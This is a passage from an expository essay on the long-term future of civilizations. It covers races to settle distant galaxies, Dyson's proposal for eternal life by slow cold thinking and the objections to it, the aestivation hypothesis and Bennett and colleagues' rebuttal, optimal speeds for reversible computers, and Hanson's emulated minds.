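Launching for distant targets immediately may therefore be a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, one of two groups has 80% of a solar system's resources, sets out for a place 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The other would take 361 years if it went straight there. If it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can build faster ships and arrive after 214 years. Gathering for less than seven years isn't enough to win, and gathering for more than 40 gives the first group too large a lead.

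Groups might also race for galaxies they don't want to use. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" everywhere to stop dissidents from escaping beyond its reach. Two civilizations that both prefer to leave the universe alone might each claim as much as possible, in case the other did so first.

### Settlers who spend everything on speed

If a race lasts many generations, competition can change what the settlers are like. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonies that grow around stars and then send ships to settle new ones. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star, so it belongs to whoever arrives first.

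Suppose that ten of a colony's ships typically survive to found new colonies. Some of its descendants could trade part of this surplus for speed, by leaving earlier or building fewer but faster ships. They would reach the empty stars before the others. Their own descendants could then make the same trade, and this would continue until the settlers at the frontier traveled as fast as they could without dying out. At that point, on average, just one ship from each colony would survive to found another, and everything else the colony produced would go into ships that were lost on the way.

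These settlers are sometimes willing to wait. Hanson finds that if the danger per light year is constant, colonies at the frontier wait to launch until their growth starts to slow, because a fast-growing colony can soon send many more ships. In a steadily advancing wave of settlement, they also have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave, but they discount whatever falls behind it. Hanson suggests that if the first settlers had the same preferences, they wouldn't leave the solar system until economic growth slowed.

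His result depends on many generations, differences between colonies and little central control. Armstrong and Sandberg object that probes could fly directly to almost every galaxy, so at most two rounds of settlement would separate any colony from the home system. Competition would then have little time to select for speed. An agent that built the same goals permanently into every probe would also remove the differences that selection depends on.

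Sandberg doubts that racing would use up most resources. The volume of space an agent can draw on grows with the cube of the distance, so a hundred million times as much energy per probe requires a region only 464 times as wide. Settlers could still waste a great deal if everyone had reached the highest possible speed and launched extra probes to improve their chances of winning the race. Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly humanity's descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

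### Rivals from other galaxies

An expanding civilization also limits how far others can spread, because each can claim only what it reaches first. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018), S. Jay Olson models how often such civilizations appear and how fast they grow. He thinks superintelligence will probably be able to expand at high speed. If so, people should expect to see no sign of other civilizations unless they are extremely common.

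A civilization that spreads at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its first light does. If one starts a billion light years away and spreads at 99% of light speed, then, ignoring the expansion of space, its first light takes a billion years to reach Earth and its probes arrive only about 10 million years later. By the time anyone on Earth can see it, it has covered 99% of the distance. If people launched equally fast probes at that moment, the two sides would meet about 5 million light years from Earth. If both had started at the same time, they would have met 500 million light years from Earth.

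An agent that wants to compete with distant rivals must therefore start before it sees them. How much it loses by waiting depends on how far away they are. The figures below assume rivals in every direction that start at the same time as the agent's planned launch and travel at nearly the speed of light:

| Distance to the rivals | Territory lost by waiting a million years |
|---|---|
| No rivals within reach | 0.02% |
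| 1 billion light years | 0.3% |
| 100 million light years | 3% |
| 10 million light years | 27% |
| 1 million light years | everything |

Nobody knows which row applies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached the Milky Way from 388 million galaxies, yet there is no evidence that any did. Sandberg takes humanity's existence as evidence that fast-expanding civilizations can't be very common. But people could only have evolved where no such civilization had already taken over, so they would see an empty sky even if much of the rest of the universe were occupied.

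An agent whose nearest rivals are a billion light years away can reasonably wait a million years to raise its chance of success from 50% to 50.2%. But even a few decades may be too long to wait if it has a rival in its own solar system.

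## Dyson's proposal to live ever more slowly

An agent that has gathered all the resources it can reach must still decide how fast to use them. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He concluded that a finite store of energy would be enough if living things thought more and more slowly. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) reject this conclusion but credit Dyson with the first serious treatment of the question.

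Dyson assumes that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain, not its material. On this assumption, minds could move into computers, or even into clouds of dust grains, that work in extreme cold. If the material mattered, life would always need warmth and liquid water, and would end when the energy to keep warm ran out.

### Why a colder mind gets more from each joule

In quantum mechanics, the energies of a system set the rates at which it changes. Dyson imagines copying a creature state by state, but with every energy multiplied by some factor, such as a tenth. If the temperature of the surroundings is also reduced to a tenth, he assumes that the copy is alive, has the same experiences and does everything at a tenth of the speed. He calls this the biological scaling hypothesis and admits that no experiment can currently test it. The hypothesis applies to creatures redesigned for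 each temperature, not to an existing animal, such as a lizard, that gets cold.

On this assumption, a creature's subjective time depends on its temperature:

u(t) = f ∫ θ(t′) dt′

Here u is the number of "moments of consciousness" the creature has lived through by time t, and θ is its temperature in kelvins. The constant f is 1/300 per kelvin per second, so a creature at 300 K has one moment each second. At 3 K, a moment takes 100 seconds.

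The creature uses energy at the rate

m = k f Q θ²

where k is Boltzmann's constant and Q is what Dyson calls complexity, the amount of information the creature must process in each moment. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, from which Dyson estimates a Q of 10^23 bits. For humanity as a whole he uses 10^33 bits. Temperature enters the formula twice because a colder creature lives more slowly and also needs less energy to process each bit, as with Landauer's limit.

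Dividing the power by the number of moments per second, fθ, gives the energy needed for one moment, kQθ. A person redesigned for 3 K would run on 0.02 watts and use 2 joules per moment instead of 200. The same store of energy would therefore last for 100 times as many moments and 10,000 times as long.

Suppose that a creature's temperature halves whenever the age of the universe doubles. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, but the creature lives half as fast, so it experiences the same number of moments in each. It uses half as much energy in each doubling as in the one before, so the total over all doublings is twice the energy used in the first, while the number of moments grows without limit.

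### Why it also has to sleep

Steady cooling eventually fails because a very cold body cannot radiate its waste heat fast enough. Dyson proves that the power a body can radiate is at most proportional to θ³ and to N, the number of electrons in it. The heat a creature produces falls only as θ². When the temperature halves, the creature produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much. Below about (Q/N) × 10^−12 K, it produces more heat than it can lose.

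For humanity, with the roughly 10^42 electrons in the Earth's biosphere, the minimum temperature is 10^−21 K. At that temperature, a moment of consciousness would take about ten million billion years. But any minimum temperature implies a minimum power, and a finite store of energy can't supply that power forever.

Dyson's solution is hibernation. A society is awake for a fraction g of the time and keeps radiating heat while it sleeps. The radiator stays at temperature θ, but the sleepers are much colder, so they use almost no energy. This multiplies both the rate of subjective time and the average power by g:

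u(t) = f ∫ g(t′) θ(t′) dt′

m = k f Q g θ²

The minimum temperature also falls in proportion to g, so the society can keep cooling as long as it also sleeps more.

To have unlimited subjective time on a finite amount of energy, the society must let the rate of subjective time fall no faster than 1/t and its power use fall faster than 1/t. Dyson lets both the temperature and the waking fraction fall as t^(−3/8). Subjective time then passes at a rate proportional to t^(−3/4), and power falls as t^(−9/8), which meets both conditions. Replacing 3/8 with any other number between 1/3 and 1/2 would also work.

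For a society that starts today at 300 K, his formulas give:

| Age of the universe compared with today | Temperature | Time awake | Subjective years lived since today | Energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 9.5 K | 3% | 500 billion | 68% |
| 100 million times | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 5.5 trillion | 90% |
| 10^16 times | 0.0003 K | 0.0001% | 550 trillion | 99% |

Under Dyson's proposal, a society that has used 99% of its energy can still continue forever on the rest. Dyson estimates that a society as complex as humanity would need about 6 × 10^30 joules in total. He compares this with eight hours of the Sun's output, but at its present power the Sun emits that much in a little over four hours. The energy in a galaxy could support a society about 10^24 times more complex.

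### The cold floor, the alarm clock and the last state

Krauss and Starkman accept the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument. They agree with Dyson that a civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy, and they calculate that this holds however the universe expands. But since 1979 astronomers had discovered that the expansion is accelerating. If the cause is a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy that never thins out, space will always contain faint radiation at a fixed temperature of roughly 10^−30 K. A radiator can't cool below that without a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each moment of life then requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store can sustain only a finite number of moments. Dyson's 6 × 10^30 joules would sustain humanity for at most about 10^50 moments.

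Krauss and Starkman argue that hibernation would fail even without this floor, because something has to wake the sleepers. An alarm clock uses power and has a minimum working temperature. It will also break eventually, and nobody will be awake to repair it. If an alarm had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at each use, the sleepers would have only an even chance of waking from all of the first 700 million sleeps. For them to have any chance of waking every time, forever, the risk of failure would have to shrink fast enough from one sleep to the next that the risks added up to a finite total. Krauss and Starkman think a limited supply of matter rules this out.

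Krauss and Starkman's most general objection is that a mind would run out of new states. A computation that gives off heat leaves the computer with less energy. A finite system has a lowest energy state, and only finitely many states within reach above it, so it can't keep losing energy forever. Reversible computation gives off less heat, but a mind with a finite memory must erase something to make room for new experiences, and erasure gives off heat. The mind might avoid erasure by endlessly rearranging the same data, but Krauss and Starkman don't count that as life.

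### Dyson's dust cloud

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) replied that both sides could be right about different kinds of life. Digital life processes information in separate steps, as a computer does, while analogue life uses continuously varying quantities, as a slide rule does. Dyson accepted that digital life can't last forever. Its states are separated by fixed gaps in energy, and once the temperature is far below those gaps, the system can no longer absorb or emit energy. It is then dead by Dyson's definition, because it can't process the information it still holds.

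Dyson's example of analogue life is the Black Cloud from a novel by Fred Hoyle, a mass of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. Each grain may be frozen internally, but the grains still move relative to one another. The cloud has no fixed energy gap between its states, so cooling does not freeze it. It expands as it cools, and the number of states available to each grain grows in proportion to the cloud's width to the power 3/2. A cloud a million times as wide gives each grain a billion times as many states, or about 30 extra bits.

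The cloud could therefore learn new things forever, though ever more slowly. Dyson had already considered this in 1979, writing that being "immortal with a finite memory is highly unsatisfactory". A digital memory built from a fixed number of atoms eventually fills up. An analogue memory could store a number in the angle between two stars. Future astronomers could measure that angle to more digits as the universe expanded, but the number of digits would grow only with the logarithm of time.

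### Which objections stand

The dust cloud answers the objection about finite states, but the minimum temperature is still a problem. The cloud has to keep cooling and expanding forever. With a cosmological constant, it couldn't cool below the temperature of the background radiation or hold together across distances that light can no longer cross. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a later book by Dyson for the point that his scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

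That conclusion is too broad if dark energy thins out. Freese and Kinney show in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* that the temperature floor can then fall quickly enough for hibernation to work, even though the expansion keeps accelerating. The result depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. If w stays at any constant value above −1, even −0.99, the floor falls in proportion to 1/t. A society can then follow Dyson's schedule, which requires it to cool more slowly than the floor does.

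Freese and Kinney also suggest that an expanding horizon would keep making lower energy states available, which would answer the objection about finite states, but they call this argument speculative. They still expect memory to remain finite because the accelerating expansion carries new material out of reach, so although life might go on forever, no individual could remember all of it. They don't address the alarm clock problem, which still applies to any life that hibernates.

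Measurements can't settle the question yet. If w is constant, one combination of data described in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) puts it at −0.971 ± 0.021, which is compatible with both −1 and values that would let Dyson's schedule work. Other analyses let w change over time and favour such a change by 3.1 to 4.2 standard deviations, below the five physicists usually require to announce a discovery. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) reports that the strength of this evidence depends heavily on which supernova observations researchers include. Even a firm discovery would cover only the past few billion years, so it wouldn't show that dark energy will keep thinning forever, as Dyson's society requires.

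Fading dark energy could also be bad for life. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse. Its contents would then heat up, and life would have to think ever faster to fit an endless subjective future into the time left. Dyson calculated that this can't work, because life that stayed close to the rising background temperature would need infinite energy for a finite number of moments, and life that ran hotter would still need infinite energy.

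If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the minimum temperature alone rules out eternal life, whether digital or analogue. If dark energy thins out forever, the question remains open, and the main difficulties are the alarm clock and the finite memory.

### The best pace for a finite life

A finite future could still be extremely long. In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate that a civilization in a universe with a cosmological constant could process at most about 10^120 bits using energy collected in one place. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) puts the limit at about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations, based on how much entropy a civilization could dispose of. With Dyson's figure for humanity's complexity, even the lower limit allows about 10^87 moments. But Krauss and Starkman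 point out that computing power can't keep doubling every 18 months for more than 600 years, because 400 doublings would bring it to their limit.

Slowing down also helps a society that has a deadline. Suppose it has energy E and must finish by time T, perhaps because its matter will decay. Power rises with the square of temperature, so a burst of fast thinking uses more energy than it saves by resting afterwards. Under Dyson's formulas, the society gets the most subjective time by keeping to a single temperature, provided that its surroundings are cold enough. It then lives for

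u = √(fET/(kQ))

moments. If it has four times as long, it can run at half the temperature and live through twice as many moments on the same energy. At 300 K, Dyson's 6 × 10^30 joules would last humanity about 46 billion years. If matter lasted for 10^34 years, humanity could spread that energy over the whole period at a little under a billionth of a kelvin and live for about 2 × 10^22 subjective years.

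This pace suits an agent that has little energy but plenty of time. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a proposal for detecting alien computers by their waste heat, notes that cold computing gives the most computation per unit of energy, while hotter computing gives the highest rate of computation per unit of mass. An agent with little hardware and a lot of fuel might therefore prefer to run hot.

An agent that is impatient or in danger may do best to live fast at first. If it discounts each moment by calendar time, Dyson's formulas imply that it should start hot and let its temperature fall each year by its discount rate plus its hazard rate. At a combined rate of 1% a year, it would use half its energy in the first 35 years. With humanity's complexity and Dyson's energy budget, its ideal starting temperature would be about nine million kelvins, so in practice it would think as fast as its hardware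 could stand. An agent that is safe and discounts only by its own subjective time has no such reason to hurry.

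## The proposal to sleep until the universe is colder

Dyson's society does some thinking in every age. A civilization could instead gather its resources early, do almost nothing until the universe has finished cooling, and only then start to think. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the biologists' word for sleeping through a hot season. They offer it as a possible answer to the Fermi question of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large and old universe. On their hypothesis, aliens exist but are mostly inactive.

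### What a joule is worth later

Even a civilization with reversible computers has to erase some information. It needs blank memory for new results and must correct errors, such as bits flipped by cosmic rays. Sandberg says in the podcast interview *Physical limits and the long-term future* (Clearer Thinking, 2024) that error correction will probably use the most energy in the long run. By Landauer's limit, erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the heat goes into the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, now at about 2.7 K.

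This radiation cools as space expands. In the long run, its temperature follows

T(t) = T0 × e^(−Ht)

where T0 is the present temperature and H is the rate at which space expands. The dates that Sandberg and colleagues give imply that the temperature halves every 10 to 14 billion years. It stops falling after about 1.4 trillion years, at 2.67 × 10^−30 K, the same floor that Krauss and Starkman used against Dyson. By then the temperature will have halved about 100 times, and 2^100 is roughly 10^30. A joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today.

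Sandberg and colleagues calculate that converting the Earth's mass into energy once the universe has cooled could power about 100 times as much computation as converting the whole observable universe now. The observable universe has about 10^28 times the mass of the Earth, but each unit of energy would power about 10^30 times as much computation after the wait.

Energy used one halving of the universe's temperature too early allows half as many erasures, and energy used ten halvings too early allows about a thousandth as many. This loss applies even to a civilization that expects to last far longer than a trillion years, which might want to start early because the wait is such a small part of its future.

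### Why the wait ends

The civilization has a reason to stop waiting eventually because the sky has a minimum temperature. If the sky cooled forever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and the civilization would never use its resources. Sandberg and colleagues also suggest an earlier stopping point, when the sky reaches 10^−8 K in about 270 billion years. Below that temperature, further cooling no longer makes memory more reliable, because bits flip mainly through quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb.

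A civilization also warms itself. If it uses power P and radiates the heat from a sphere of radius r, its temperature settles at about

T = (P/(4πσr²))^(1/4)

as long as this is well above the temperature of the sky. Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. Sandberg and colleagues take a civilization the size of a supercluster, with a radius of about 163 million light years. If it used just one watt, it would settle at 2.8 × 10^−11 K and could erase 3.8 × 10^33 bits a second.

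Because of the fourth root, a civilization that spends its store over 10,000 times as long works at a tenth of the temperature and erases ten times as many bits in total. Sandberg and colleagues compare three rates at which it could burn a supercluster's ordinary matter:

| Working temperature | Power | How long the fuel lasts | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^−6 K | 5.7 × 10^21 watts, like a dim red dwarf star | 10^33 years | 10^90 |
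| 10^−8 K | 10^10 watts, like a large power station | about 6 × 10^44 years | 10^93 |
| about 10^−30 K | about 10^−75 watts | about 10^130 years | 10^115 |

The paper gives 10^80 for the first case, but its formulas yield about 10^90. At the lowest temperature, the civilization would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure.

Only the slowest rate comes close to the full gain of 10^30, and it requires matter to last almost indefinitely. Protons may decay after about 10^33 or 10^34 years. A civilization that has to burn its supercluster within 10^33 years gains a factor of only about 360,000 over working at today's temperature. It also has little reason to sleep for more than about 260 billion years, because after that its own heat would keep it warmer than the sky.

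The comparison with the Earth depends on the same condition. If a civilization spread the Earth's energy over 10^33 years, it would still run at about 5.6 × 10^−11 K, even with a radiator the size of a supercluster. It could then do as much computing as burning about 140,000 Suns would allow today. That is an enormous gain, but far less than the observable universe would provide.

Some kinds of physics would change the plan more drastically. If dark energy eventually tore everything apart, the civilization would have to use its store before then, though Sandberg and colleagues think there would probably still be time for a long sleep. And if the civilization could turn energy into something valuable without computing, the temperature wouldn't matter.

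### Who would be willing to wait

As an answer to the Fermi question, the hypothesis needs six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
2. They can spread over large regions and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their problems of coordination.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations choose to sleep.
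6. A sleeping civilization is hard to see.

Sandberg and colleagues consider early civilizations and wide expansion likely, but find it hard to judge whether civilizations can coordinate well enough or defend what they hold. Several of the assumptions matter only for explaining why we see no other civilizations. A civilization deciding whether to sleep doesn't need to be early or invisible, but it must stop its own members from waking up and using the stored resources.

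The civilization also has to be patient. Besides the safety of mature civilizations, Sandberg and colleagues give further reasons to expect a low discount rate. A civilization that discounted the future heavily would never have begun projects that take millions of years, so those that control galaxies are likely to be patient. They have probably learned most of what they can from the present universe, so they would miss little by sleeping. Finally, Sandberg and colleagues cite the philosopher John Broome's argument that it may make sense to discount commodities but not value itself, such as well-being.

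The rate would have to be extremely low if it ran in calendar time. Waiting pays only while the civilization's discount rate and hazard rate together are lower than the rate at which the sky cools. If the cooling takes 1.4 trillion years, that is about one part in 20 billion per year. The figures below are for a civilization that has no impatience at all but could lose everything while it sleeps:

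| Chance per year of losing everything | Chance of lasting 1.4 trillion years | Average computing, compared with spending the store now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 trillion | 87% | 9 × 10^29 times as much |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 25% | 2 × 10^29 times as much |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1.2 million | 8 × 10^23 times as much |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^61 | practically none |

In the third row, waiting is still the better choice by this measure, even though a civilization that waits will almost certainly lose everything. In a forum discussion of the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, one commenter suggests that extra computing probably brings steeply diminishing benefits. A civilization that valued computing this way would care much more about surviving than about the size of the gain, and might well refuse the gamble in the third row.

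### Work that has to go on during the sleep

If a civilization switched itself off completely, others might take its galaxies while it slept. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect it to leave machines on guard. These would stop its own members from using resources early, keep out invaders and prevent young civilizations from wasting resources, perhaps by banning them from launching self-reproducing probes. A young civilization with time to arm itself could take a lot of resources to defeat, so the guards might ignore small civilizations or act before they grew. Two sleeping civilizations that wanted only resources might leave each other alone, since each could destroy its own resources before the other took them.

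The guards also have to last. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a system can have a real chance of surviving forever if it keeps adding backups, and that it can add them very slowly. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of failing in any year, failures are independent, and surviving copies replace the lost ones at the end of the year. The system starts with two copies and adds two more each time its age grows tenfold. The chance of losing every copy is then at most 9% in the first nine years, 0.9% over the next 90 and 0.09% over the next 900. The total over all time is about 10%. After a trillion years the system would have only 26 copies.

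This partly answers the worry about alarm clocks that Krauss and Starkman raised against Dyson's sleepers, since a civilization that sleeps only once doesn't need an endless supply of matter for backups. But the copies may not fail independently, since a design fault or a war could destroy them all together. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sandberg also asks how someone who wanted to sleep for a trillion years could contract with others to wake them and be fairly sure the others would do it.

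The other task is to prevent waste. Sandberg and colleagues don't think a sleeping civilization would bother to put out stars, since stars turn so little of their mass into light. Black holes are a larger loss for a civilization that needs matter to build with, because about 2.5% of the material that forms stars ends up in them. The civilization could reduce this loss by scattering dust through gas clouds, which would make the clouds cool faster and break up into smaller stars. Distant observers would then see unusually few massive blue stars.

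The most ambitious project would be to gather more galaxies before the expansion of space carries them away. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization could collect about 2,700 times as much mass as its own supercluster contains, though moving it would consume over 90% of the mass within reach. Astronomers could detect such a project from far away by looking for clusters heavier than standard cosmology predicts, or for signs that something is preventing matter from escaping into the space between galaxies. Since nobody has seen galaxies being moved this way, Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers nearby either care little about matter outside their own region or don't mind if their colonies lose touch with one another.

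Several people in the forum discussion found this too convenient. Stars lose only a small share of their mass, but the amount is still enormous, so a sleeper should want to save it. If the loss is too small to bother with, the guards have little reason to stop an impatient neighbour from living on starlight. Civilizations that use matter at once would also tend to multiply and spread faster than those that leave it alone. This last objection fails only if the guards are strong enough to keep such civilizations out.

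### Erasing without the cold sky

Bennett and colleagues raise a more basic objection, based on physics. They argue that a civilization loses nothing by erasing bits now, because it doesn't have to send the waste into the sky. Their argument concerns entropy, the disorder in a system, measured here in bits. Erasing a random bit removes one bit of entropy from a memory and adds at least one bit somewhere else.

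Sandberg and colleagues didn't state their argument as a precise model, so Bennett and colleagues built one. It contains a memory full of random bits, a machine that erases them, a store of energy and a "bath", meaning a body so large that absorbing heat doesn't change its temperature. The bath represents the background radiation and cools over time. The store can supply a lot of energy but can't absorb entropy, so all the memory's entropy must go into the bath. To take in N bits of entropy, a bath at temperature T must also take in N × kT ln 2 of heat, which the store has to provide. When the bath's temperature halves, the same store can power twice as many erasures, so waiting is worthwhile in this model, as Sandberg and colleagues say. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the argument fairly, though they stress that he and his co-authors have not endorsed the model.

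Almost everything in the present universe has less entropy, or disorder, than it could have with the same energy. Physicists call the difference negentropy. A civilization can use negentropy to erase data at a fixed rate of one bit of negentropy per bit erased, whatever the temperature of the sky, so waiting for a colder universe would not let it erase more data with the same supply.

For example, a civilization might have two blocks of matter, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, that each need one joule to warm by one kelvin. An ideal engine can use the heat flow between them to power a machine that erases memory and moves the memory's entropy into the colder block. No energy leaves the system, so both blocks end at 250 K. By then the civilization has erased about 5 × 10^22 bits and still has all 500 joules as heat, which it can use again when the sky is colder.

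Bennett and colleagues work out how many bits an engine can erase by letting a warm body cool to the temperature of the sky:

N = C/(k ln 2) × (R − 1 − ln R)

Here C is the body's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one kelvin, and R is the body's temperature divided by the sky's. The formula gives exactly the same total number of erasures under two different plans for the blocks. In one, the civilization uses the temperature difference between the blocks today and then uses the cold sky at the end. In the other, it leaves both blocks untouched until the end. Each erasure today therefore means one fewer later. Hanson writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post about the comment, that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

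Waiting becomes worthwhile only once the civilization meets two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach well enough to stop wasteful processes within that matter and wasteful heat exchange with the sky. It must also have used up all the differences within that matter, so that everything is at the same temperature.

After that, waiting matters a great deal. Suppose the matter is at 300 K and the sky will cool from 3 K to 0.03 K. A civilization that acts at once erases about 94 C/(k ln 2) bits, and its matter cools to 3 K. If it then acts again each time the sky cools by 1%, these further rounds add only 0.02 C/(k ln 2) bits in total. A civilization that waits until the sky reaches 0.03 K erases 9,990 C/(k ln 2) bits. Acting after each small drop adds so little because a tiny temperature difference yields almost no useful work, yet the heat still escapes.

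Even then, a civilization can postpone having to wait. Bennett and colleagues suggest that it could build a large insulated box and trap some of the background radiation inside. The trapped radiation is colder than the civilization's other matter, so an engine can run between the two, and the civilization keeps the heat that flows into the box. It can keep building boxes until it runs out of matter. This gives it a reason to acquire even cold and inert matter, which would otherwise be useless as a source of negentropy. Both sides therefore expect an advanced civilization to gather resources quickly, and they disagree only about whether it would then go dormant.

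Bennett and colleagues make a strong case that a civilization need not wait for the universe to cool. But their formula also implies that most of the computing would come late. Once the sky reached its lowest temperature, the two blocks could in principle allow about 2 × 10^55 erasures, so the 5 × 10^22 available today are a negligible part of the total. A civilization might not bother with those early erasures. It would still have reason to act now if it wanted results soon, or if the matter's negentropy would otherwise be wasted, as happens when stars shine into a cold sky. One commenter in the forum discussion asks how collecting that starlight today could reduce the amount of computing available later.

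Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether the incentive to wait would persist in a more realistic model of the universe. The background radiation exchanges heat ever more slowly as it thins out, insulation has limits, and atoms are too large for a civilization to divide matter as finely as the theory allows. The argument for waiting also applies equally outside computing, for example to a civilization that loses energy to friction while arranging matter into works of art the size of galaxies.

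Sandberg and colleagues write that cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings always wastes energy. Bennett and colleagues reply that an ideal heat pump can cool one body and warm another, and that an engine running between the two can later recover the energy. A civilization could therefore keep its memory cold, which would reduce errors, without waiting for the universe to cool.

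Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that the largest black holes are already far colder than the background radiation, and that those with a billion times the Sun's mass will remain so for 520 billion years. A black hole of that mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^−17 K, so a civilization that could use it to absorb waste heat would in principle have a gain of about 4 × 10^16 without waiting.

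### Whether the authors have replied

Sandberg and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct answer. Their original paper already acknowledges that a civilization could erase information using something other than energy, such as an ordered collection of spinning particles. But they assume that making such a collection takes work "unless it can be found naturally untapped", whereas Bennett and colleagues think that untapped reservoirs are everywhere.

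Sandberg's later statements fit either view. In *What is the upper limit of value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that nobody can correct errors forever at a finite temperature with a finite amount of "energy or negentropy", but they don't discuss whether it is better to wait. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Sandberg explains that a computer can swap unwanted bits into blank memory without using energy until the memory fills up. Blank memory is the kind of reservoir that Bennett and colleagues describe, and its capacity doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky.

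### The best speed for a reversible computer

If a civilization need not wait to begin, it still has to decide how fast to run. Bennett and colleagues point out that erasures are not the only cost. Pushing a computation forward at a finite speed causes something like friction, and the entropy this produces in each operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. But errors may appear at a constant rate per second, so a slow operation leaves more time for them. If τ is the time per operation, the total cost of each operation is

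cost = a/τ + bτ

where a measures friction and b measures how fast errors build up. The cost is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

τ = √(a/b)

and the lowest cost is 2√(ab). As an illustration, let a be 1 and b be 0.01, so that the best time is 10 seconds. The table shows what a computer could do with a store of 1,000 units of negentropy:

| Time per operation | Cost from friction | Cost from errors | Total cost | Operations completed | Time until the store runs out |
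|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 990 | 17 minutes |
| 5 seconds | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 10 seconds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 14 hours |
| 20 seconds | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 22 hours |
| 100 seconds | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 990 | 28 hours |

A computer running at a tenth of its best speed wastes as much per operation as one running at ten times that speed. At half or twice the best speed, it uses only 25% more resources per operation than it would at the best speed.

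The best speed depends on how reliable the computer is. If errors became 100 times rarer, the best time per operation would rise from 10 to 100 seconds, and each operation would use a tenth as much negentropy. Sandberg and colleagues note that colder and heavier memory makes fewer errors, so a civilization with such memory should run its computers more slowly. The civilization as a whole need not slow down if its work divides into independent parts. For example, 10,000 computers that each take 10 seconds per operation complete 1,000 operations a second. A civilization with plenty of negentropy but few computers should run each of them faster, because these speeds are best only when negentropy is the limit.

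An impatient agent should also run faster, at least to begin with. If the agent in the table discounts the value of each operation at 0.01% a second, its best plan is to start at about 2.3 seconds per operation and slow down gradually, reaching 10 seconds just as the store runs out. It finishes in about four hours, after completing roughly 3,250 operations instead of 5,000.

Correcting errors can also drain the store during a long sleep. If bits kept flipping at the same rate while the computer was idle, correcting them would use up the whole store in 28 hours, even if the computer performed no other operations. A sleeping civilization would have to keep its memories in a much more stable form than a working computer uses. Sandberg and colleagues think this is possible, because bits built from large amounts of matter would almost never flip by accident.

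In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson advises running slowly but starting as soon as possible. He adds that a civilization would need to stay fairly active anyway, to watch for attacks and be ready to respond.

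## Uploaded minds that set their own speed

Friction and errors determine a reversible computer's best speed. A person living on a computer would also have to pay for the machine, find work and keep up with friends, and each of these could favour a different speed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a society of such people. He assumes that someone learns to scan brains and run them as software before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. The uploads, which he calls ems, are cheap to copy. They take over nearly all work and compete until most earn little more than they cost to run.

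Keith Henson suggested that sexual competition would push ems to run as fast as physically possible. Hanson disagreed and argued on Overcoming Bias that supply and demand would set their speeds, so ems would run faster only where the extra speed was worth its price.

### What a faster mind costs

A brain's neurons work in parallel, but one fast processor can simulate many of them in turn. An operator can double an em's speed by using twice as many processors, each simulating half as many neurons. This about doubles the price. Hanson expects price to stay proportional to speed from about a millionth of human speed, or lower, up to about a million times human speed.

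Let c be the yearly cost of running an em at human speed. At s times human speed the cost is cs a year, so a budget B lasts B/(cs) calendar years. In that time the em lives through

s × B/(cs) = B/c

subjective years. The speed cancels out. A given budget buys the same amount of subjective life at any speed in this range, and the speed only decides when the em lives it.

| Speed relative to a human brain | Calendar time needed to live 100 subjective years | Chance of living them all with a 1% hazard rate per calendar year |
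|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 53 minutes | almost certain |
| 1,000 | 37 days | 99.9% |
| 1 | 100 years | 37% |
| 1/10 | 1,000 years | 0.005% |
| 1/1,000 | 100,000 years | practically none |

Danger gives an em a reason to live fast, since it can finish its life before much goes wrong. But living slowly lets it earn more interest per subjective year. If an em has enough money for 100 subjective years and earns 5% per calendar year, it can run at five times human speed on the interest alone.

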